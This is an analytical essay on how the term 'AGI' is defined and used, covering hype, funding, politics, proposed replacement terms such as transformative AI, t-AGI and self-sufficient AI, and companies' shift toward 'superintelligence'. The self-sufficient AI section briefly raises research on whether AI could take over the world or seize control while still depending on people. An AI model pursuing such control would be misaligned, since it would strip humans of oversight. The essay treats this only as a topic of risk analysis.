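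A term can guide people even if it is only roughly defined. Gallie called democracy "extremely vague" but not hopelessly so, and people have organised revolts and written constitutions in its name. On a smaller scale, the term "AGI" directed researchers away from programs that each did one job. Helen Toner's point about vagueness implies that this defence gets weaker as AGI gets closer, because researchers far from a goal need only a general direction, while those near it need to know exactly what the goal is.

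### Deep hype, money and government

Belsunces Gonçalves examines how companies and investors use the vagueness. He defines deep hype as overpromising that lasts a long time because it concerns the transformation of civilisation at some indefinite date, so almost nobody can check it now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints.

Belsunces Gonçalves traces this to uncertainty about what exactly AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money, as well as its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, ethics and human survival. Company leaders respond to this uncertainty with stories. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of curing terrible diseases, finding new sources of energy and colonising the galaxy. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such stories "sociotechnical fictions",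 imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' effect on the climate. According to the institute, he reasoned that people are bad at cooperating to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it. Nobody can weigh a known amount of pollution against the benefits of an undefined machine, but the argument makes the pollution seem minor by comparison.

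Politicians have also adopted the goal. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, cites the White House launch of Stargate, a data-centre project, in January 2025. Belsunces Gonçalves puts the project's planned cost at $500 billion. He also argues that executives gain influence over regulation by warning about AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate about AGI's dangers in May 2023. Altman is also behind Worldcoin, which offers a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI, so he is selling a remedy for a problem that OpenAI is helping to create.

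The investments, speeches and testimony are on record, and investors did not wait for researchers to agree. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round came the following month. AI has improved so much since the survey that the same researchers might now answer differently.

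Belsunces Gonçalves has weaker evidence about motives. He writes that changing forecasts of AGI often reflect funding cycles, but the forecasts he lists come mostly from different people and don't all concern the same thing. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and in 2025 Hassabis expected AGI to begin in 2030. To support the claim, he would have to compare one person's forecasts over several years with the dates when that person was raising money. He also wrongly credits Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin with coining the term, and he misdates the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, placing it six days after Altman's testimony in May.

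The AI Now Institute adds that warnings of catastrophe have helped the industry by making AI look all-powerful and encouraging the United States to race China. That may well be true, but such warnings can still be correct. People can also act on a rough warning, as a town can prepare for a flood without knowing how deep the water will be.

Some of the promises made about AGI can be checked. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could help people discover new scientific knowledge. Mathematicians have since checked new proofs by AI systems without deciding whether the systems were AGI.

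## Replacements proposed by researchers and analysts

In 2026 Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued that it was time to stop using the term "AGI". She described its meaning as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when AI was far from all of them, but the best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it may meet them years apart.

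Toner imagines three people discussing AGI who all think they are talking about the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including its consciousness.

In February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose speakers expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years. They also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When Cotra asked about this, some of them set aside the moderator's demanding definition of AGI and replied that AGI more or less existed already.

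According to Toner, people mainly use "AGI" to predict a phase change, after which the world will work differently, or to point out that AI can still improve a great deal. For a phase change, she recommends naming the milestone that would cause it, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, which could start an intelligence explosion, or AI as adaptable as a person, which could cause huge and permanent job losses. She suggests that people who mean AI can still improve say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or use "superintelligence", which she considers distant enough to be a useful pointer.

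Her advice about milestones is good, because other people can check whether a named milestone has been reached. "Superintelligence" was not as good a choice. One reader replied that people were already watering it down, and in September the US government ordered its agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for everything they had called AI.

Another option is to keep the term and replace the test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* agrees that "AGI" has become a term of hype, but proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a computer trains for a job, such as call-centre operator, and then does it with continuing feedback. To pass, it must work as well as a skilled human. The test covers learning as well as performance, but one pass shows only that the system can learn one job. Testers would still have to decide how many jobs a system must learn to count as general.

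### Transformative AI and PASTA

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition in society "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He needed the term to help decide what to fund at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He put the chance of developing transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

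He meant the term to be more inclusive than AGI, superintelligence or "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys. An AI that greatly accelerated one important field of science could change the world while lacking most human abilities. Halden, the imaginary program that only designs catalysts, could never be AGI, but it would be transformative AI if the cheap fertiliser it made possible changed civilisation enough.

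"Comparable" leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. A system meets it by satisfying any of three conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people eventually credit with causing such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
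- It is a technology based on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is the main cause of such a transition.

Only the condition about jobs lets anyone classify a system before the transition happens. Its fixed base year also avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, whose standard can change as machines make some kinds of work cheap. But this condition, the easiest part of the definition to check, describes an ability rather than an effect, much like Nils Nilsson's employment test.

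In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser admits that most people who encounter the definition, which compares AI's impact to that of the industrial revolution, misunderstand it. He partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars.

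Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred "transformative AI" to "AGI" and "human-level AI", but they found four definitions of it. One covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task and falls short of superintelligence, regardless of its effects. The White House and consulting firms were also describing ordinary AI as "transforming" business and daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore proposed three levels of transformation, all of which require practically irreversible change. Nuclear weapons are an example of the first level, because they mainly changed warfare and international relations. Electricity is an example of the second, because it changed the whole economy, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are examples of the third, because they changed the nature of civilisation.

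It is still hard to say when a change is as large as the industrial revolution. By the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates, the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, growing more than it had during the whole of that revolution. Since much of the growth in the following decades required software, someone could argue that software is already transformative. When a reader raised this problem, Karnofsky conceded that "transformative AI" was too vague a term to give to professional forecasters, but said he had not seen a better way to point to something important. Toner defends "AGI", as the term was used twenty years ago, in much the same way.

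Economists adopted the term "transformative AI" and looked for ways to measure it. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, credited Karnofsky with the definition and noted that it concerns outcomes, whereas "AGI" and "human-level AI" concern the technology. They listed indicators such as wages, productivity, interest rates and workers' share of income, but doubted that any single number would mark a sharp boundary. They also considered "80% of human tasks" a poor threshold, because machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people now do other things.

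They discussed a threshold of 30% annual growth in real output, about ten times the average since industrialisation. An economy growing at that rate would double in under three years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a lower threshold from their later work: productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, 3% would be enough. AI could therefore count as transformative under the later threshold without meeting the earlier one.

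Growth figures also become available only after a change has happened, and may not reflect it. An economy that grew by only 1% a year could still become unrecognisable over 150 years. Toner prefers indicators such as energy use, noting that some of the people who have thought most about the subject expect enormous changes that might not show up in economic statistics.

Sceptics also use the term "transformative AI". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines it by observed economic impact, because any list of tasks drawn up in advance might omit important ones that nobody has thought of. The term has also spread through academic institutions. The National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference on transformative AI in September 2025, and the University of Chicago Press published the resulting book, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and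 Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). Forbes (2026) reported that economists had organised a public statement urging policymakers and technology leaders to understand "the economics of transformative AI".

Some of those who use the term "transformative AI" have gone back to defining it by ability. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the organisers asked conference authors to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They describe this as millions of systems that equal or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive domain and work 10 to 100 times faster than people, which is close to Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) goes further and requires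 machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans, while OpenAI's definition of AGI requires only most such work. Halden would not meet either definition of transformative AI, although Karnofsky chose the term so that it could include systems of this kind.

In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a more specific term, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), for one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid the debates about AGI, since systems that could do this work might change the world even if they couldn't do many other things. He reasoned that a shortage of minds limits progress. If AI systems could do research, they could find cheaper ways to make more AI systems, which could then do the same.

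The definition doesn't specify how much faster progress would have to become. Scientists might go from automating 90% of their work to 99% over many years, with no sudden acceleration. Automating research also may not remove other limits on it. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would restrict innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited.

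Karnofsky apologised in a footnote for the acronym PASTA, and one reader suggested "R&D automation" instead. Wording similar to the reader's has caught on more than PASTA. Toner's list of milestones omits PASTA but includes "fully automated AI R&D", a narrower idea because it covers only research on AI.

### t-AGI and self-sufficient AI

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, kept the term "AGI" but replaced its single threshold with a scale. He used "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to do the task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

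| Time *t* | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | developing an app, negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | founding a start-up, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | basically everything |

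The scale stops at a year because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. Ngo chose time because he thought staying coherent over a long task was difficult for both people and machines, and that training systems on long tasks took more computing power and time. He also extended the scale to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*, and Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. As one reader pointed out, nobody could get 8 billion people to collaborate on a task for a year, so nobody could make this comparison directly.

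In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. The scale let people state disagreements in numbers. For example, one reader predicted that AI would reach 2,000 seconds in 2026 and guessed that Ngo would predict 100 seconds. By contrast, people who disagree about when "AGI" will arrive can't easily tell whether they differ over dates or definitions.

METR also measures AI by how long tasks take people, and its results suggest that t-AGI leaves out reliability. GPT-6 Astra's figure falls sharply when the required success rate rises, but Ngo's definition doesn't specify how reliably a system must beat the experts on each task. Even Astra's higher figure, about 12 hours, would not make it a 12-hour AGI, because METR's tests focus on software and computer use, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks.

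A more basic objection is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take an expert a month, but only the sensor requires a month of building up new ideas. Ngo replied that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but would master them closer together than people might otherwise expect. AI has since done better on some of his own examples than on others. Systems can now make mathematical discoveries, but the one that ran a San Francisco shop lost money. One shop is weak evidence about business, but the contrast suggests that a single value of *t* hides uneven ability, as an average test score does.

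In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that a good chatbot clearly would not meet. A population of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that support them, is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. Eventually they would also have to invent new technology as materials ran short.

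The post followed an argument about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. Cotra thought it wasn't, partly because it couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. She complained that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore people and are interpreted in very different ways. She thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, and expected many people who say AGI is already here to find this forecast absurd. She wanted a term that would bring out such disagreements.

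Cotra's milestone also serves her research on whether AI could take over the world, since AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she acknowledges that AI might seize control while still depending on people for physical work, so she doesn't want anyone to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and what companies build. If people still maintained the power grid by hand, a very capable AI might not survive without them. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after AI can run them, and anyone who doubts that has an important disagreement with her.

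In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving. He points out that humanoid robots have poor hands and would need frequent, expensive repairs, and that much of what chip-factory workers know isn't in any textbook. Someone would also have to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1% of the work that a robot couldn't. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on workers' knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Their forecasts differ by decades, but each seems to understand what the other is predicting, unlike most people who argue about AGI.

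Nobody can run the full test, because it would require all humans to be dead. Observers would have to infer the answer from how much work people still do, and Cotra expects a period in which it is unclear whether the few remaining workers are replaceable. She calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and thinks weaker versions would be more useful for policy. For example, governments could ask how many people a given population of AIs still needs and how specialised those people's skills have to be.

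Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI in 2025. Toner recommends "self-sufficient AI" as one of her alternatives. So far, most people who use the term already follow debates about AI risk.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence and sapience

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "general". It argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be either. The co-authors include Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of deep learning.

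People call human intelligence general because an educated adult can do many different things and because people can learn to specialise in almost any subject. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people are measuring generality by the range of things humans do. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, which is difficult for computers. People are bad at chess, which didn't matter for survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he is good only compared with other people, since programmers can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues think humans feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

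Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could run. They argued that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

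This reply is correct but doesn't settle what "general" means. Shane Legg suggested the word to distinguish a machine with many abilities from programs that did one thing each, and people are general in that sense. Carlsen's defeats show a limit on how well people can do one task, not on how many tasks they can learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no algorithm is best for every problem. The theorem applies to performance averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, so some agents can still score higher than others. Even so, no finite machine could do well in every environment.

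Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They want the term to avoid two practical problems with AGI. Definitions based on human abilities ignore valuable work that no human can do, and definitions based on performance require testers to keep adding to an endless list of tasks. Under SAI, a company could use separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry.

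The paper proposing SAI acknowledges that François Chollet's definition is the closest existing one, and SAI keeps some of the problems the paper finds in other definitions. "Any task humans can do" still makes humans the standard and gives testers an endless list to sample from. The abstract is less demanding, requiring only "anything important that we can do". The paper leaves "utility" undefined, so nobody can say which tasks outside the human range count. It also doesn't specify whether to measure speed in hours, examples or energy. The choice of measure matters because GPT-6 Astra was efficient in actions on ARC Prize's games but probably not cost-efficient.

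Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialists will beat generalists also looks less secure than it did in February, because Astra, a generalist, does extremely well at advanced mathematics. They can reply that such a model may contain specialised parts, which they also count as specialisation, but this makes the prediction hard to refute. Few people, if any, appear to have adopted their term.

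*Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, a forum post from November 2023, had already proposed the abbreviation "SAI" for "sapient AI". The post objects that people use "AGI" both for systems that only answer questions and for systems that pursue goals and teach themselves. The difference matters for safety because an AI that suggests how to improve a city is less worrying than one determined to improve it.

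The post describes sapience as active understanding. For example, someone who has just heard of the platypus might picture one, realise they don't know how big it is, and ask. A sapient AI would similarly test its own ideas, notice gaps and try to fill them. The author expected this ability to bring some agency, because the system has to pursue understanding as a goal, and self-awareness, because it can apply the same process to itself.

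The author considered several other names, but thought "superintelligence" sounded too distant, "artificial sentience" suggested feelings and moral worth, and "self-aware agentic AGI" was clumsy. One commenter saw no need for a new term and suggested describing more exactly what people and machines each do. City planners use software to analyse street designs, for example, so the commenter considered it misleading to say that AI designs cities. The author replied that explaining this every time would be cumbersome.

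A more serious problem is that the properties may not arrive together. AI agents now pursue goals for hours, but Cotra noted in January that they still lag behind people at learning on the job and at long-term memory. A term that requires both agency and lasting learning can't describe a system with only one. The author was never sure that "sapience" was the best choice, and it doesn't seem to have caught on. Later posts on the same forum included *What’s a better term now that “AGI” is too vague?* in May 2024 and *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?* in September 2025.

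### The proposals compared

"Transformative AI" has spread furthest, although it is one of the hardest terms to check. A funder backed it, and a conference and a book followed. Ben Goertzel's circle gave "AGI" much the same advantages. The vagueness of "transformative AI" may also have helped, since economists could adopt the term and choose their own thresholds. In the table, "the event" means the large effects that make people care about the milestone.

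| Term | What it measures | Who could check it | Recognisable before the event? | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI's effect on the world | economists and historians | mostly not; the condition about jobs is an exception | economists, grant-makers and some sceptics |
| PASTA | ability to do all the work of research | research organisations that try working without people | yes, if the ability comes well before faster progress | mainly Karnofsky; others discuss automated AI research |
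| t-AGI | length of expert work that AI can beat | testers who can recruit and time experts | yes | some forecasters; METR uses a related measure |
| Self-sufficient AI | ability to survive and multiply without people | engineers who study supply chains, but only indirectly | partly, by counting the people still needed | Cotra, Toner and others who discuss AI risk |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | speed of learning new tasks | testers, once they agree on tasks and units | yes, in principle | its proposers |
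| Sapience | active understanding, self-awareness and agency | nobody yet, for lack of an agreed test | unclear | almost nobody |

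## The names companies chose when they moved away from AGI

Toner and Cotra proposed terms that would help people argue more clearly about AI. Company leaders were also looking for alternatives to "AGI", but they had investors, customers and contracts to consider. The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (December 2025) described chief executives as "jumping ship for any other term they can find".

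| Term | Who used it | When | How it relates to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial capable intelligence | Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection AI | 2023 | a stage before it |
| Safe superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever's company of that name | June 2024 | beyond it |
| Powerful AI | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | similar, but at the level of top experts |
| Useful general intelligence | Amazon | by 2025 | similar, with the stress on usefulness |
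| Artificial jagged intelligence | Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | describes existing AI |
| Personal superintelligence | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | beyond it |
| Humanist superintelligence | Suleyman, by then at Microsoft | July 2025 | beyond it, in chosen fields |

### Terms that describe an ability

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" in *MIT Technology Review* and in his book *The Coming Wave*. He used the term for AI that can achieve complex goals with very little human oversight, and he expected such AI to arrive before AGI. His test was to give a system $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing.

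This definition is operational, since anyone can check a bank balance, but the balance also depends on luck and competitors. If thousands of people ran equally good systems on the same website, they would compete away one another's profits, so a system that passed the test one year might fail it the next without getting any worse.

Amodei defined "powerful AI" at length in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided "AGI" because he found the term imprecise and loaded with hype and science-fiction associations. By his definition, powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. It need not have a body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it could run millions of fast copies, which Amodei called a "country of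 geniuses in a datacenter".

The number of copies and their speed depend on how many chips a company owns and how efficiently it uses them. A model that matched the best scientists but was too expensive to run in more than a few copies at once would meet only part of the description. Including copies and speed suits the essay, which is about how quickly AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, but it means "powerful AI" describes an industrial operation as well as a model. The phrase "most relevant fields" is also open to interpretation.

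On Lex Fridman's podcast, Pichai used "artificial jagged intelligence" for the AI of the time, which could do impressive work and then miscount the letters in a word. He guessed that the term came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It describes uneven ability, so it can't replace "AGI" as the name of something to build.

Amazon used "useful general intelligence" to describe the goal of a San Francisco laboratory that builds agents to operate web browsers and other software. The phrase implies no particular level of ability, and what counts as useful depends on the user. The laboratory kept "AGI" in its name.

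### Superintelligence with an adjective

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. In its founding statement, the company said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, but did not define "safe" or "superintelligence". Siegler joked in *The Endless Rebranding of AI* in July 2025 that it was almost as if Sutskever had known others were about to co-opt "superintelligence" and had wanted to make his own intentions clear.

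Meta and Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence" the following year. Zuckerberg told The Information, in an interview that Siegler quotes, that Meta's mission was to "deliver personal superintelligence to everyone in the world". He said other laboratories wanted instead to automate all economically productive work. He thought people would use some of their superintelligence on grand problems, but most of it on simpler things in their lives.

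Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence" on 30 July, hours before Meta reported its quarterly results. In *Mark Zuckerberg promises you can trust him with superintelligent AI*, Field quotes his description of a tool that "helps you achieve your goals" and notes his enthusiasm for delivering it through smart glasses. "Personal" specifies who directs the system, but the description doesn't specify how capable it must be, so a good human secretary would also meet it.

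Suleyman used "humanist superintelligence" in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* in the same month. He meant technology for solving hard social problems, such as energy, medical care and food, as opposed to "AGI or superintelligence for its own sake". In November 2025 Microsoft launched a superintelligence team under him (Rediff, 2025). He then described the term more fully in a post on Microsoft's website, as very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within set limits and tends to specialise.

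Suleyman describes a specialised superintelligence, whereas Nick Bostrom's has to be broad. Halden, the imaginary catalyst designer, is too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition, but it could be an excellent superintelligence under Suleyman's description because it makes food cheaper and can't do anything else.

"Safe", "personal" and "humanist" describe what a superintelligence is for or how it will behave, which Bostrom deliberately left out. Companies can use these adjectives before they have built anything, and nobody can check whether they are true until the system exists.

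### Altman's changing view of "AGI"

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", and added that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. By August, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), he was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". He objected that companies and individuals used different definitions, and that one of these, AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, was unsatisfactory because the nature of work keeps changing.

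OpenAI's own charter has this problem, but the company did not drop the term. According to *'It's missing something'* (Milmo and Kerr, 2025), OpenAI called GPT-5, released that same month, a "significant step" on the path to AGI. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described progress in two ways that do not require a definition of AGI: the discoveries AI might make, and the length of the tasks it could do, which had risen from a few seconds of a programmer's time to more than an hour.

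Altman's remarks in 2026 are harder to reconcile. In July, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman looks back on OpenAI's hardest year"), by 龙, reported him as saying that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reported that, around the beginning of September, he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term". Hermes is a personal blog and a weak source for a quotation, but the remark resembles what Altman had told CNBC. Within days, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

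Someone can consistently think that a term is badly defined and that a system will soon meet most of its definitions. Calling the term irrelevant while running a company whose mission is written around it is less consistent. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reported that in 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a note reaffirming the company's commitment to AGI that benefits all of humanity.

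### Why the companies changed their wording

Executives usually blame the meaning of "AGI" for the change. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that Dario Amodei had "always disliked" the term, that his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated", and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce described AGI as marketing "hypnosis". Dario Amodei is the most convincing, because he gave his reasons in 2024 and supplied a detailed alternative. If Zuckerberg and Sutskever wanted a clearer word, "superintelligence" was a strange choice, since neither defined it, and Siegler found *The Wall Street Journal* treating "AI superintelligence" and "AGI" as two names for one thing.

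Some companies may have switched to "superintelligence" because they were aiming beyond AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already used the word in a May 2023 post on how to govern superintelligence, which they described as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In this usage AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence, so talking about superintelligence doesn't mean abandoning AGI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI", told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" and that the term's early users expected machines to pass it. This explanation fits OpenAI but not Meta, which wanted its superintelligence to help with everyday life.

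OpenAI and Microsoft had a reason to be careful about the term AGI that no other company had, because their contract attached consequences to an announcement of AGI. Siegler writes that it also barred Microsoft from working on AGI itself. He suggests that calling its goal "humanist superintelligence" might let Microsoft work on the most advanced models anyway. The best evidence that the contract affected what people published is a *Wired* report, cited by Goldman, about a debate inside OpenAI over a paper on measuring AI progress. Some people there worried that the paper could complicate a later declaration of AGI.

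The contract's influence on Microsoft's choice of name is less certain. A new agreement in October 2025 freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, yet Microsoft called the team it launched about a week later a superintelligence team. Suleyman had been promoting the word for months by then, so the company may just have kept using it. OpenAI's Brockman made his announcement only after "AGI" had lost its contractual effect, as one would expect if the contract had been holding people back. But the announcement also came with a much better model, so its timing doesn't show whether the contract or the model mattered more.

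Another explanation is that the technology disappointed people. Goldman considers the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 one of the biggest reasons the term fell out of favour, because users had expected a breakthrough and got incremental improvements. That may explain why executives spoke less about AGI that autumn, but it can't explain most of the new names, because at least six of the seven in the table were in use before GPT-5 came out. Gizmodo went further and argued that companies were abandoning the term because large language models could not reach AGI. The models' progress in 2026, including proofs of famous open problems, makes it hard to believe that the companies had privately given up on reaching it.

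The evidence that companies chose these names to calm public fear is mixed. "Safe", "personal" and "humanist" are reassuring words, and Suleyman presented his version as an alternative to an "AI-god" that might squash everyone. But "superintelligence" is an unlikely choice for calming the public, because people who know Bostrom's book find it more alarming than "AGI". Zuckerberg warned in his letter that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", as Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) noted.

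The evidence that fear mattered is better for 2026, though it mostly concerns the term "AI". Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) quotes Axios on an effort by President Trump and chief executives to "shed AI's toxic branding", and cites a poll in which 68% of people backed a bill to slow AI down. In August, Altman admitted he had been wrong to make the technology seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Most of the companies' new names predate these remarks by at least a year.

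Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thinks the companies are more worried about regulators. He told Goldman that calling AGI "not a useful term" lets OpenAI avoid regulation while it keeps building more powerful models, and that it would be smarter for companies to discuss AGI only with their investors. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. OpenAI has opposed some regulation. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York politician Alex Bores points to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Lobbying can stop a bill directly, but disparaging "AGI" helps only if the bill uses that term. A law that defines frontier models by the computation used to train them applies whatever the company calls its goal.

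The wish for a brand explains Meta's choice best. Zuckerberg had earlier committed Meta to "building full general intelligence", the same goal as other labs. By mid-2025 its Llama models had fallen behind, and he was spending heavily on hiring to catch up. Presenting "personal superintelligence" as "a different thing than what the other labs are doing" let Meta claim its own goal rather than be compared with labs that were ahead of it. The phrase also suits a company that sells social apps and glasses to individuals, just as "useful general intelligence" suits one that sells business software. "Powerful AI", by contrast, is too plain to be much of a brand, and Pichai would hardly have wanted a brand that draws attention to his products' mistakes.

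### What the companies call it in late 2026

The term "AGI" returned with GPT-6 Astra in September, although Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Reporters disagreed on what OpenAI meant by the term, citing two different definitions that the company has used. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, defined it as systems generally smarter than humans, while Axios gave the definition based on economically valuable work.

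OpenAI was using "superintelligence" at the same time. In April it had published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper on preparing society for superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* explained the term as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. Anthropic staff also used "superintelligence" rather than their chief executive's term. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

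Google has mostly stayed with the older terms. A chief scientist on its Gemini models, quoted in The Verge's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*, prefers to "steer away from AGI conversations", but Google DeepMind still publishes research on measuring progress towards AGI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Amazon both used plain "AI" in their October quarterly results, according to *"AI 대신 SI"* ("'SI' instead of 'AI'") (문, 2026). On Meta's call, Zuckerberg spoke of delivering personalised "SI" to everyone. By then the US government had ordered its agencies to write "Super Intelligence", so a company's use of the phrase that month could reflect political pressure. Meta is a partial exception because it had been using its own version for over a year, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026).

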